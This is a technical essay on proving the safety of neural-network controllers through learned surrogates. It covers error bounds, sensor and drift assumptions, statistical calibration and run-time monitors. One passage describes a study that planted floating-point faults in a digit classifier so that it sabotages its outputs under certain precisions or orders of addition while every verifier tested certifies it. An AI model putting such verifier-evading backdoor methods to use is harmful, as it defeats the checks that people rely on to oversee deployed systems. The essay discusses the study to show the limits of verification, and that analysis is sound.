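The racing cars crashed because one assumption behind their proofs, that every laser ray returns the distance to the nearest wall, was false. A proof about a surrogate supports a claim about the machine only if every assumption in a chain of such assumptions is true. The table lists them in the order the argument uses them, from the software that checks the proof to the condition of the plant months later. The validity region is the set of states and inputs over which someone claims a bound on the surrogate's one-step error, which is the distance between the next state it predicts and the plant's actual next state. The first row draws on *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), which presents an attack on verifiers.

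| | Assumption | Evidence that can support it | A documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The verifier's "yes" holds for the network as the computer executes it | A verifier that follows the precision and order of the deployed arithmetic | Szász and colleagues planted faults that every verifier they tested missed |
| 2 | The one-step error stays below a bound everywhere in the validity region | Fresh measurements of the plant across that region | The glucose network of Bagheri and colleagues had a small average error and broke every physiological rule they first checked |
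| 3 | Runs stay in the validity region | A reachable set, widened by the error bound, that fits inside it; logs of runs | Ha and Schmidhuber's agents moved into states where their learned game was wrong |
| 4 | The measured state is the true state | Comparison with a better instrument | Ivanov and colleagues' cars read reflected laser rays as open space |
| 5 | The proof covers the time between steps, and delays | Continuous-time analysis; measured delays | For a taxiing aircraft, the provably safe area shrinks when the controller acts more often, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* |
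| 6 | The specification describes the physical harm | Review by people who know the plant; accident records | Sirman et al. rule out an overdose, but not a useless dose |
| 7 | The plant does not change after the measurements | Repeated measurements | In a simulated refinery in *Staying Alive*, a leaking valve made a trained model's errors 10 to 100 times larger than milder changes did |

### What a proof can settle

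Verifiers usually analyze a network that calculates with exact numbers. The computer in the machine uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, since subtracting 2^24 before adding the 1 gives 1 at either precision.

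Szász and colleagues built such sums into a network that recognizes handwritten digits, so that their result switched the rest of the network between normal and sabotaged behavior. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, to check whether small changes to an image could change the network's answer. All ten set-ups wrongly certified some of the images, because each verifier used the precision at which the network behaves normally.

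The behaviour of other versions depended on the order of additions, which can vary with the processor, the software library and even the number of images processed at once. One version worked normally when a graphics card running PyTorch processed ten images at a time, but failed when it processed them one at a time. All the verifiers detected that version. Six of the ten set-ups missed a version that was harder to detect, which failed in one of the eight environments tested. All ten missed the hardest version, which worked normally in all eight environments but would fail under certain other orders of addition.

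A verifier with exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because its theorem would describe the exact network and not the one that runs. If the machine always uses the same precision and order of operations, and the verifier's bounds account for both, the bounds contain the actual output. Szász and colleagues don't supply such a verifier, but they mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as another option.

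These faults were planted deliberately in networks that classify digits, so the study is not evidence that controllers often fail this way by accident. When a team has trained a small controller itself, rounding will normally change a command by much less than the safety margin, and the proof can include a small allowance for it. Rounding is a greater concern when the network comes from an outside supplier or when the property has no margin. For example, SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) illustrates. Rounding could therefore make a prediction rise with more insulin despite a proof that it never does, though only by a tiny amount. Researchers have begun to write certificates for the rounded computation, for example in *Lipschitz-Based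 Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

The software around the verifier can also go wrong. Sirman et al. passed a property of their antibiotic controller from a specification language to a verifier and then to a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The verifier couldn't handle one kind of inequality that the translation produced, and they considered the automatic replacement for it unsound, so they rewrote the property. The proof assistant accepts the verifier's answer without a certificate it could check, and they concede that a bug in the solver could invalidate the proof.

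A proof can also show that runs stay in the validity region, provided that the error bound is right. The verifier widens the reachable set at each step by the largest possible error. If the widened set lies inside the region, the bound still applies at the next step. However, the region must be chosen before the reachable set is known. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* solves the same problem for a simplified model of a controller by trial and error. The method simulates some runs, draws a region around them with a margin, computes the reachable set, and enlarges the region if the set extends beyond it. For a surrogate fitted to data, each enlargement also requires new measurements. The theorem covers only the disturbances it allows for, so others, such as someone emptying a bucket into the tank, can still push the system out of the region.

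Proofs about discrete-time models usually cover the state only at the end of each step. Suppose the tank's valve raises the water level by 0.3 m in the first half of every step, and the drain lowers it in the second half by a fifth of the level at the start of that step. The level at the end of the step is then 0.8 × level + 0.3, exactly as the surrogate predicts. But if the level starts at 1 m, the water would reach 1.636 m in the middle of the sixth step, so it runs over the 1.6 m rim. The surrogate predicts 1.336 m before that step and 1.369 m after it.

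Delay can do similar harm. Suppose the tank has been standing at 1 m and its controller commands a change of 0.3 − 0.2 × level, using readings that are three steps old. The level then climbs to 1.604 m by the ninth step. The surrogate of the tank itself, which adds the commanded change to the current level, is still correct at every step up to the rim.

Most analyses fix the time between commands. In the taxiing problem, earlier work assumed one command per second, so at 5 m/s the aircraft travels 5 m on each command. A faster controller usually performs better, but it needs more steps to cover the same time, and the verifier's overestimate grows with each step, so a team may be tempted to verify a slower loop than the one it will run. The continuous-time paper avoids this by treating the controller as acting at every instant. In each small cell of the state space, it replaces the controller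 with a linear formula plus an allowance for the difference, and it checks that the states during a step stay where the formula is valid. This covers the time between steps but leaves out the controller's delay, which engineers have to measure on the machine and build into the model.

### What only measurement can support

Bounding a model's one-step error against a measured plant requires measurements across the validity region, and a low average error is not enough. Bagheri and colleagues trained their glucose network on 40 simulated days for each of 20 virtual patients, after dropping ten others whose simulated glucose went negative. Its root-mean-square error on the test data was 3.03 mg/dL, far below their limit of 12 mg/dL, yet a verifier found violations of every physiological requirement they checked. In the data, 99.75% of the readings were in the normal range and 0.11% were low,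 so the average error barely reflects errors on low readings.

The sensor needs a check of its own. Suppose the tank's gauge reads 12 cm too low. The controller lets in more water than it should, and the level heads for 1.62 m while the gauge shows 1.5 m. Until the tank overflows, the readings follow the rule

next reading = 0.8 × reading + 0.3

exactly. Comparing the surrogate with the gauge therefore shows no error at all, and no amount of data from this gauge would reveal one. A ruler would.

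### When a second network stands in for the camera

A gauge's error is a single number, which a proof can allow for. A controller that steers by camera receives an image, and no equation gives the image for each state. One solution is to train a network to generate the image from the state.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verifies a controller for a small aircraft that taxis along a runway with a camera on its wing. The controller receives an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The paper replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network produces images and is trained against a discriminator network, which is trained to tell them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's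 position, its heading error and two random numbers, called latent variables, that represent everything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives one network that turns four numbers into position and heading estimates. This network is much easier to verify than one with 128 pixels as inputs. The possible positions and headings were divided into 16,384 cells, and for each cell the verifier computed the range of steering commands that any values of the latent variables could cause. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it gets near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

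Katz and colleagues state that the guarantee covers the images the generator can produce. Several steps separate those images from a real runway. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and show 200 m of one runway. The team trained a GAN on them, then trained a simpler network to imitate its generator because most verifiers couldn't handle the original design. They later noticed artifacts in images at the edges of the latent range and cut the range of both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent combinations from the theorem. The cut was probably harmless, since their measure of how well the generator covers the training images barely changed, but they made it after seeing the first verification results.

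To measure coverage, they took each training image and searched for the closest image the generator could produce for the same state. This showed that another generator seemed to produce only images of the gaps between centre-line dashes. But the measure can't reveal conditions missing from the training images. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

The measure also compares pixels, while the proof needs the controller to react to the generated image as it would to the real one. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train their surrogate for that directly. They cover patches of each image, record how much the controller's action changes, and give more weight to the pixels that affect it most. They also penalise any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images.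 They use no latent variables, because wide latent ranges force the verifier to consider images that no camera would produce. This made the bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But their surrogate generates only one image per state, whereas a real camera produces different images from the same place as the light changes. The surrogate is also trained on what one controller reacts to, so a team that retrains the controller should check the surrogate again.

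Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but tie each latent variable to a physical quantity with a stated range, such as the lighting. The theorem then covers conditions that someone can check on site, for example with a light meter. On simulated images held out of training, their model was more accurate than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. In an emergency-braking test with a GAN as the camera, their procedure decided the whole state space, while an earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. With their own model on the color version of the test, it decided more than 80%. A state also counts as decided if the controller is found to fail there, so these figures don't measure how much of the state space is safe. The theorem covers only the quantities that the model includes, so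 it doesn't cover fog unless fog is one of them.

In all three studies, equations describe how the vehicle moves, so the camera model is the only learned part of the environment. A learned plant would add a second learned model, and errors in one can increase errors in the other. A wrong image leads to a wrong command, which can take the plant to states where the plant's surrogate is untested. Each network's error needs to be measured separately, because the errors can partly cancel in a test of the whole loop.

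### What rests on judgment

Sirman et al. prove that their controller never raises the concentration of vancomycin, an antibiotic, above the level that risks kidney damage. They note that the treatment fails if the patient gets too little, but the theorem doesn't cover this, so a controller that gave every patient almost no vancomycin would also satisfy it. They built their network to demonstrate the method and didn't evaluate how well it treats patients.

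The definitions contain a less visible gap. The theorem lets a patient start treatment with any drug concentration up to the limit, but the total it bounds includes only the doses the controller gives. The controller accounts for the drug already in the blood when it chooses the first dose, but for later doses it uses a total that omits that drug. A patient who starts near the limit could therefore exceed it while the theorem's total stays below it. Measuring the concentration before each dose and giving the controller the result would close the gap, but the theorem as written describes a controller without these measurements.

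Bagheri and colleagues had trouble turning medical knowledge into formulas. One requirement concerns when insulin in the blood peaks, but their network predicts only glucose. They wrote a formula about glucose instead, and it is identical to their formula for a different requirement. After all the properties failed, they adjusted thresholds and ranges by trial to make the properties more likely to hold, and they say that physicians are needed to choose the thresholds. One version of "insulin lowers glucose" that passed applies when the glucose readings are between 211 and 220 mg/dL and the patient receives five units of insulin at the last reading. It requires the network to predict at most 230 mg/dL half an hour later. A network that predicts a 10 mg/dL rise after the dose would satisfy it.

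A verifier can't detect such gaps, because they concern the meaning of the formula. One simple test is to write down a few controllers that nobody would want, such as one that never gives a dose, and check whether the specification rejects them. People who know the plant have to judge whether the specification also rules out harms that the list missed.

*Staying Alive* defines drift as a change in the plant's parameters that is much slower than the plant's ordinary motion. It gives two reasons why a trained network tends to miss drift. The training data may cover too short a period, or the change during that period may be too small to see in the sensor noise. Even a small change can use up a safety margin. If the tank's valve wears until it lets in 0.33 m per step instead of 0.30 m, the level rises toward 1.65 m and the tank overflows. Measurements can show that the plant still matched its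 surrogate last week, but someone has to judge how long to rely on that result.

The paper's remedy is to update the network's weights with each new measurement, which takes less than a second even for its refinery model. But a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones, and no team could repeat a proof like Waite and colleagues', which took years of computing time, after every update. In one refinery run, the update also adapted the model to a faulty sensor reading, so its predictions matched the sensor but not the plant.

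### A budget for the assumptions that have numbers

Suppose a team estimates a 5% chance that its error bound is wrong, a 1% chance that a run leaves the validity region and a 0.5% chance of a sensor fault during a run. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of the three chances, 6.5%, because adding them counts any overlap more than once (the union bound). If the remaining assumptions hold, the proof applies whenever none of the three happens, so the run is safe with a probability of at least 93.5%.

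Multiplying 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.995 gives 93.6%, but this assumes the three events are independent. They probably aren't, because a faulty sensor can cause the controller to steer the plant out of the region. The union bound doesn't require independence and gives a lower bound of 93.5%.

The sum mixes two kinds of number, though. The 1% and the 0.5% are frequencies, so in 1,000 runs the team should expect about ten that leave the region and five with a sensor fault. The 5% is a confidence level. The team calculated one bound from one set of measurements, using a method that gives a wrong bound for 5% of such sets. All 1,000 runs rely on that same bound, so it holds in every run if it is right, but it can be wrong in every run if it is not. The 93.5% is therefore the probability, before anyone takes the measurements, that the bound will be right and that one later run will go well. It doesn't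 mean that about 65 of the 1,000 runs will be unsafe.

For a machine in service, it is better to state the confidence level and the share of safe runs separately, by saying that with 95% confidence, at least 98.5% of runs are safe. This matters more as the machine is used more. If each run independently has a 1.5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad run in 100 is about 78%, while the chance that the bound is wrong remains 5%. Failure rates per run also depend on how long a run lasts. A sensor with a 0.5% chance of failing each hour has up to a 4% chance of failing during an eight-hour run.

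The frequencies are estimates as well. If none of 300 runs left the region, the team can be 95% confident that the exit rate is below 1%, which leaves a 5% chance that this bound is wrong. Showing at the same confidence that the sensor's fault rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 fault-free runs. With three estimates at 95% each, the team can be 85% confident, by the union bound, that at least 98.5% of runs are safe. To get back to 95% overall, it needs about 98.3% confidence in each estimate, which for the region means about 410 runs without an exit instead of 300.

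Other guarantees also combine a proof with sampling. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a proof to cover every value of an image generator's latent variables, and a statistical bound from a sample to cover the starting states. Neither the proof nor the bound gives the probability that a real camera captures an image the generator can't produce.

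Nobody has a frequency for that, or for the chance that a specification leaves out a harm, the plant drifts next year or a software update changes the order of additions. Leaving these out of the sum without comment amounts to setting them to zero, and putting in a guess of 1% each would make the total look like a measurement. Bagheri and colleagues list combining confidence from different kinds of evidence as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the team should state these assumptions in words next to the figure, as conditions under which it holds. Unlike a sensor fault that affects one run in a hundred, a failed assumption can affect every run. Once the tank's valve has worn, for example, every long enough run overflows and the 93.5% no longer holds.

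## Measuring the model error and carrying it through the proof

If an engineer knows the surrogate's maximum one-step prediction error, they can calculate how far apart the plant and the surrogate can be after k steps. If the safety margin is larger than that distance, the proof covers the plant too, provided the other assumptions linking the network to the machine hold.

### How one-step errors add up

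Let P(s) be the state the plant reaches one step after state s with the controller running, and F(s) the surrogate's prediction for the same step. The calculation uses a bound e on the one-step error, so P(s) and F(s) are at most e apart for every s in the validity region. It also uses the surrogate's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which one step of the surrogate can multiply the distance between two states. If L is 0.8, the predictions from two states 10 cm apart are at most 8 cm apart.

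Run both systems from the same starting state, and let $p_k$ and $f_k$ be the states of the plant and the surrogate after k steps. The distance between them, $d_k$, starts at zero. At each step the surrogate would mispredict the plant's move by at most e, even from the plant's own state. It also starts from a slightly different state, and one step multiplies that difference by at most L:

$$d_{k+1} = \|P(p_k) - F(f_k)\| \le \|P(p_k) - F(p_k)\| + \|F(p_k) - F(f_k)\| \le e + L\,d_k.$$

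So $d_1$ is at most e, $d_2$ is at most e + Le, and after k steps

$$d_k \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1} \quad \text{for } L \neq 1.$$

If L is exactly 1, the bound is k × e.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for systems with randomness, where e and the gap are distances between probability distributions. They show that the bound is exact for deterministic linear models, so e and L alone can't give a better one. The plant's Lipschitz constant can also replace the surrogate's, and then the error bound only has to hold at states the surrogate visits, which a verifier can work out in advance. But nobody knows the Lipschitz constant of a measured plant, so in practice one uses the surrogate's, and the error bound has to hold at the states the plant visits.

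Asadi and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions, but a controller chooses its actions based on the state, which changes L. Without the controller, the tank surrogate adds the commanded change to the current level, so L is 1 for a fixed list of commands. With e = 2 cm, the gap could then reach 60 cm after 30 steps. With the controller running, a higher level leads to a smaller command, so L is 0.8 and the gap never exceeds 10 cm.

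The bound holds only while the plant stays in the validity region. A verifier can show that it does by checking at each step that the widened reachable set fits inside the region. The region therefore has to be larger than the set of states the surrogate visits. The tank's surrogate stays below 1.5 m, but with a 10 cm margin, someone has to measure its error at levels up to 1.6 m.

### Safe, unsafe or undecided

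For the tank, the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … never exceeds 5, so the real level always stays within 5e of the predicted one. The predicted level stays below 1.5 m and the rim is at 1.6 m, which leaves a margin of 0.1 m. If e is 0.02 m, the gap between the real and predicted levels is at most 0.1 m, so the proof still rules out an overflow. If e is 0.05 m, the gap could be as large as 0.25 m, and the proof no longer rules one out.

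A tank whose next level is 0.8 × level + 0.32 shows that this limit is not too cautious. It differs from the surrogate by 2 cm at every step, and its level rises towards 1.6 m without passing it.

The same calculation can show that the plant fails. Suppose e is 0.02 and a run of some other surrogate with L = 0.8 reaches 1.75 m. If the real level had stayed at or below the rim, the error bound would have held throughout, and the real level would have been within 10 cm of 1.75 m, which is over the rim. So the tank overflows. Between the two cases, the surrogate can't settle the question:

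| One-step error e | Largest gap | Safe if the predicted peak is at most | Unsafe if the predicted peak is above | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 0.05 m | 1.55 m | 1.65 m | 1.55 to 1.65 m |
| 0.02 m | 0.10 m | 1.50 m | 1.70 m | 1.50 to 1.70 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 1.35 m | 1.85 m | 1.35 to 1.85 m |

Two earlier examples fall in the last row's undecided band, so anyone who had known the surrogate's error would have withheld a verdict in both. The surrogate of the tank with the float valve was 5 cm too low above 1.2 m and predicted a peak of 1.5 m, but the tank overflowed. The pessimistic surrogate was 5 cm too high and predicted levels heading for 1.75 m, but the tank was safe.

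A verifier can use an oversized box to reach a "safe" verdict, which needs only an upper limit on the predicted level. An "unsafe" verdict needs an actual run of the surrogate, because part of the box may contain no run. Abate and colleagues, who build the error into the model as a disturbance, point out that an unsafe result for this widened model doesn't carry over to the original system. The failing path may be one that the original system never takes. An overflow of the tank is certain only when every path within the allowed gap of the surrogate's run goes over the rim.

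If the result is undecided, the engineer can use a more accurate surrogate, which narrows the band, or a more cautious controller, which lowers the predicted peak.

### When nearby states move apart

Now suppose that L is 1.1 and e is still 0.02 m. After 30 steps the bound is 0.02 × (1.1^30 − 1)/0.1, or about 3.3 m, which is twice the depth of the tank. The plant and the surrogate may still stay close, but the bound no longer guarantees it. The bound stays within a 10 cm margin for only four steps. Keeping it there for 30 steps would require a surrogate error below 0.6 mm, which is hard to check with an ordinary water gauge. Wu and colleagues verified lane following over 80 steps. Over that many steps, the bound for a loop with L = 1.1 would be about 20,000 times the one-step error.

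The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this growth as one reason many methods that plan with a learned model look only a few steps ahead.

L also depends on how one measures distance, which can make a well-behaved system look bad. Take a surrogate with two state variables:

next x = 0.5x + 2y, next y = 0.5y.

Both variables shrink to zero from any starting state. If the distance between two states is the larger of their differences in x and in y, a difference of 1 in both becomes 2.5 in x, so L is 2.5 and the bound grows without limit. If differences in y count ten times as much, L falls to 0.7. An error of e in y then counts as 10e, and the gap stays below 10e/0.3, or about 33e, for all time. A contraction metric is a distance under which nearby states move closer together everywhere, and finding one is often the hard part of a proof over long horizons.

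A verifier can also avoid using a single L by widening its reachable set by e at every step and propagating the widened set through the network. The resulting bound depends on how much the network amplifies errors around each set, which may be much less than its worst case over the region. The formula is still useful for quickly estimating whether such a proof could succeed.

### Proving the error from known equations

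If the plant's equations are available, software can prove the bound e. Abate and colleagues train a network on sampled states, then have a solver search the whole region for a state where the network and the equations differ by more than e. If the solver finds one, they add it and other nearby states to the training data and train again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the bound holds everywhere in the region.

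Abate and colleagues' loop resembles the refitting loops of ARIsTEO and FalConN, but those search for failures of the surrogate, so they can miss places where the surrogate is optimistic and doesn't fail. Abate and colleagues' loop finds these places too, because it searches for errors in either direction. It can do this only because the equations give the right answer at every state.

Mathiesen and colleagues test a water tank whose level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. They prove that a network with 12 hidden units predicts this rate to within 0.097 for all levels from 0.1 to 10. For a network with three layers of 64 units, the bound is 0.007. Under the equation, the water settles at a level of 2.25. With the small network, the level could settle anywhere between about 1.97 and 2.55, and with the larger one, only between about 2.23 and 2.27, so a safety proof that uses the larger network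 can work with a much thinner margin.

Another of their tests shows why a low average error can't replace such a proof. A network that predicts 50 steps at once had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, or a typical error of about 0.045. Their software certified a worst-case error of 0.1 on 99.03% of the region but found larger errors at two starting states near a corner. The certified part can still serve as the validity region if the system stays out of the corner.

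Once the verifier has found the network safe under every disturbance up to a proven error bound e, the result applies to the equations themselves, and every run of them from the given starting states is safe. The equations may still differ from the machine. Abate and colleagues' definition can account for this difference, but someone has to measure its bound, δ, on the machine. If the real rate of change can differ from the equations by up to δ, the network has to match the equations to within e − δ, so that a disturbance of e covers both errors.

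The reference can be another network instead of an equation. Mathiesen and colleagues also trained a network with about 4.2 million parameters on simulated runs of a chaotic system, and a second one with about 67,000 parameters to imitate it. In an 89-hour run, their method checked the small network against the large one with an allowed difference of 0.6, for states that span 60 units in each variable. Such a bound could help a team that has tested a large network thoroughly and needs a smaller one for its verifier. The certificate doesn't cover the large network's own error, which has to be added to the bound.

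A proof of this kind can depend on the system's true equations even when the model was fitted to measured data. In one experiment, *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) fits a formula to recorded runs of a two-variable system without using the true equations, but then uses them to certify the formula's error over the whole region. The paper says that the experiment does not infer error bounds for an unknown system or cover noisy data.

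The same budget can include errors in measuring the state. Each centimetre of gauge error changes the tank controller's command by 0.2 cm, so a gauge that reads 12 cm too low acts like a one-step error of 2.4 cm and raises the final level by up to 12 cm, which matches the 1.62 m in the earlier example. Many controllers get their state from an observer, a program that estimates it from sensor measurements. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) uses a network verifier to certify a bound on the long-run error of a learned observer's estimates. It tests this on two simulated oscillators with known equations and leaves systems with a controller to future work.

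### Estimating the error from data

Without equations, one can add uncertainty to a model until it covers the data. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does this for a hydraulic unit that sets the pressure in a caliper, the clamp of a disc brake. A network with 16 hidden units predicts the next pressure from the last ten measured and requested pressures. The network's errors make verification results untrustworthy, so the method adds bounded uncertainties until the network's reachable sets enclose every measured run. The network needs wider sets than a model built from physical insight. The measured runs come from eight test cases, and the procedure gives no bound on how far a run from a ninth could fall outside the sets.

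Conformal prediction adds a probability for the next run. For the tank it works like this:

1. Fix the controller and the surrogate.
2. Run the plant n times, with starts chosen the way they will be in use, and write down the largest one-step error in each run.
3. For 95% coverage, sort these n errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Use that error as e for the next run.

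With 19 runs, the 95% bound on a new run's error is the largest of the 19 errors. If the new run comes from the same source as the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest error, so the probability that its error exceeds the bound is at most 1 in 20. With fewer than 19 runs, the method gives no finite 95% bound.

"Equally likely" requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probabilities. It requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors or the quality of the surrogate. Because the recorded errors come from whole runs, the result doesn't need a validity region either. If the runs are exchangeable, the k-step bound holds for the next run with a probability of at least 95%.

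This 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 19 runs, one set in 20 gives a bound that covers less than about 85% of later runs. To be 95% confident that the largest recorded error covers at least 95% of later runs, the team needs 59 runs.

Nineteen safe runs of the plant would support about the same statement without the surrogate, but the surrogate also lets the team sort the starting states. The team can refuse those from which the predicted peak is too close to the rim, and the chance that a run begins in an accepted state and still overflows is then at most 5%. If the surrogate is inaccurate, the bound is wide and the team has to refuse nearly every starting state.

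Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, apply the technique to whole runs without the k-step bound. Their surrogate takes the parameters of a run, such as its starting state, and predicts the margin by which the run will satisfy the specification. Conformal prediction puts an interval around this margin. The verdict is safe if the interval is entirely positive, unsafe if it is entirely negative, and unknown if it contains zero. When the verdict is unknown, they split the range of parameters and try again. They use an error bound that holds with a given probability because one that holds for every parameter value is hard to get. Their data come from a simulator with parameters drawn from a distribution that the user supplies, so exchangeability holds by design. On a physical plant, the user does not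 choose the distribution of conditions such as the weather, so exchangeability is not guaranteed.

A covering argument aims for a bound without probabilities. One measures the error on a grid of states and assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the plant, which limits how much its response can change between grid points. Suppose someone measures the tank's error every 10 cm from 0 to 1.6 m and finds zero at all 17 levels. The surrogate's prediction changes by 0.8 cm per centimetre of level. If the plant's response changes by at most 1 cm per centimetre, the error changes by at most 1.8 cm per centimetre. No level is more than 5 cm from a measured one, so the error is at most 9 cm everywhere, which is far too much for the tank's margin. Showing that e is at most 2 cm takes 73 perfect measurements, and the same spacing in three variables takes about 389,000.

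The assumed Lipschitz constant is the weak point. If the plant's response changes faster between two measurements than the constant allows, the constant is too small, but no number of measurements can prove it large enough. The tank with the float valve has no Lipschitz constant, because its response jumps by 5 cm at a level of 1.2 m. The grid happens to expose the problem. A level of 1.2 m leads to 1.26 m at the next step and a level of 1.3 m leads to 1.39 m, a change of 1.3 cm per centimetre. The grid would miss an inlet that opened only between 1.23 and 1.27 m, because no measurement falls in that range.

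*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes methods that use grid sampling and Lipschitz properties to give deterministic safety guarantees for unknown systems. These guarantees have no failure probability, but they depend on a valid Lipschitz constant. Mathiesen and colleagues' method can also run without equations, but it then needs the plant's Lipschitz constant as an input. Physical limits, such as the largest flow a pipe can carry, sometimes provide this constant. Using such a limit is a judgment about the plant, and the safety claim should state it.

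### What a new controller does to the calibration

Suppose the tank with the float valve runs at the cautious setting of 0.23, so its level never passes 1.15 m. The surrogate's error is zero in nineteen calibration runs, and the 95% guarantee is correct for this controller. The owner then raises the setting to 0.3 to get more water. The surrogate still predicts a safe peak of 1.5 m, and the error calibrated on the old runs is still zero, but every run long enough to fill the tank now overflows. The new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones, because the new controller raises the water to levels where the float valve opens.

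*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) makes the same point about learned world models. Current estimates of model error often assume a fixed data distribution, but the distribution shifts when the agent's behavior changes. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut that it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates while the agent learns and marking such routes as uncertified, but the paper is a research agenda and doesn't test this.

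The surrogate can also learn the old controller's behavior, as the glucose networks did with people's insulin routines. Rajat Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, notes that engineers calibrated the constants in older error bounds by experiment, and that these constants did not carry over from one installation to another. A second tank of the same make therefore needs its own measurements.

An error bound that covers every state and input in a region still holds when the controller changes. The team has to recompute L and the reachable set, but it needs no new experiments as long as the new controller's states and commands stay inside the region. A bound calibrated on runs needs new runs for each controller, and the team should collect them after it has settled on one. If it calibrates ten controllers and picks the one with the best result, the 95% guarantee no longer applies to that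 controller. Calibrating each of the ten at 99.5% restores the guarantee, but requires at least 199 runs per controller.

### Value bounds in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller (there called a policy) learns from rewards, usually want to know a policy's value. This is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ just below 1. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, bound the difference between a policy's value in the environment and in a latent model, which predicts compressed states as the Jenga robot's world model did. They use two errors: $E_R$, the error in the predicted reward, and $E_P$, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state. If these are the largest errors over all states and actions, and the model's value changes by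 at most K per unit of latent distance, then

$$|\text{value in the environment} - \text{value in the model}| \le \frac{E_R + \gamma K E_P}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The reasoning is the same as for the tank. Each step adds an error of up to $E_R$ from the reward and up to $\gamma K E_P$ from the slightly wrong next state, so the discounted total over all steps is at most $(E_R + \gamma K E_P)/(1 - \gamma)$.

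Nobody can measure the largest error over all states of a big task, so Gelada and colleagues prove a second version with local losses, the average errors over the states and actions that the policy visits in the environment. The formula stays the same, but it bounds the average difference in value over those visited states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, extend this to safety objectives, such as the probability of ever reaching a failure state. Their latent model has finitely many states, so existing software for probabilistic systems can analyse it completely. They estimate the losses from samples.

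For a safety objective, the value lies between 0 and 1. Delgrange and colleagues assume that the latent state always shows correctly whether the system has failed, which makes the reward error zero. In a finite model, any two different states count as one unit apart, so K can be 1. With γ = 0.99 and an average transition error of 0.001, the bound on the average difference in value is 0.99 × 0.001/0.01, or about 10 percentage points.

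Discounting makes this number look better than it is. A failure at step 100 counts only 0.99^100, or 37%, as much as one at the start. The discounted value approaches the true failure probability only as γ approaches 1, where the bound grows without limit.

A bigger problem is that the bound applies only to an average. Gelada and colleagues mention in a footnote that values may be wrong in states the policy rarely visits, and for a reasonably safe policy these include the states just before a failure. The starting state is also a problem. If each episode lasts 100 steps, the policy spends 1% of its time there, so the difference at the start can be 100 times the average. A bound of 10 points on the average then gives no information about the start. To guarantee a difference of at most 5 points there, the transition error has to be about five in a million. By the rule for zero failures, confirming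 that takes about 600,000 independent steps without a wrong prediction, even if the environment is deterministic.

In Gelada and colleagues' continuous latent space, K has to be finite, so they require the model's own Lipschitz constant to be below 1/γ, which is just over 1.01 for γ = 0.99. They call this assumption relatively strong. It rules out the loop with L = 1.1, unless every episode ends after a fixed time. K still varies widely within the permitted range. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, their formula gives a K of about 5 when the model's constant is 0.8, 100 when it is 1 and 10,000 when it is 1.01. A reward that drops the moment the water passes the rim has no finite rate of change. The finite model of Delgrange and colleagues avoids this difficulty, but it has to map every real state to one of finitely many latent states.

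Delgrange and colleagues also assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy the system keeps returning to the same set of states. They note that every episodic task satisfies this because each episode starts over. A simulator can restart after a crash, but a physical drone that has flown into a wall doesn't return to its starting position, so the assumption can fail on the physical system.

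## Monitoring the assumptions in operation and wording the claim

Engineers measure a surrogate's error before the machine goes into service, but the machine can change afterwards. A run-time monitor is a program that compares each measured state with the one the model predicted while the machine runs, and reacts to a mismatch. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a monitor from the safety proof.

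### A test derived from the proof

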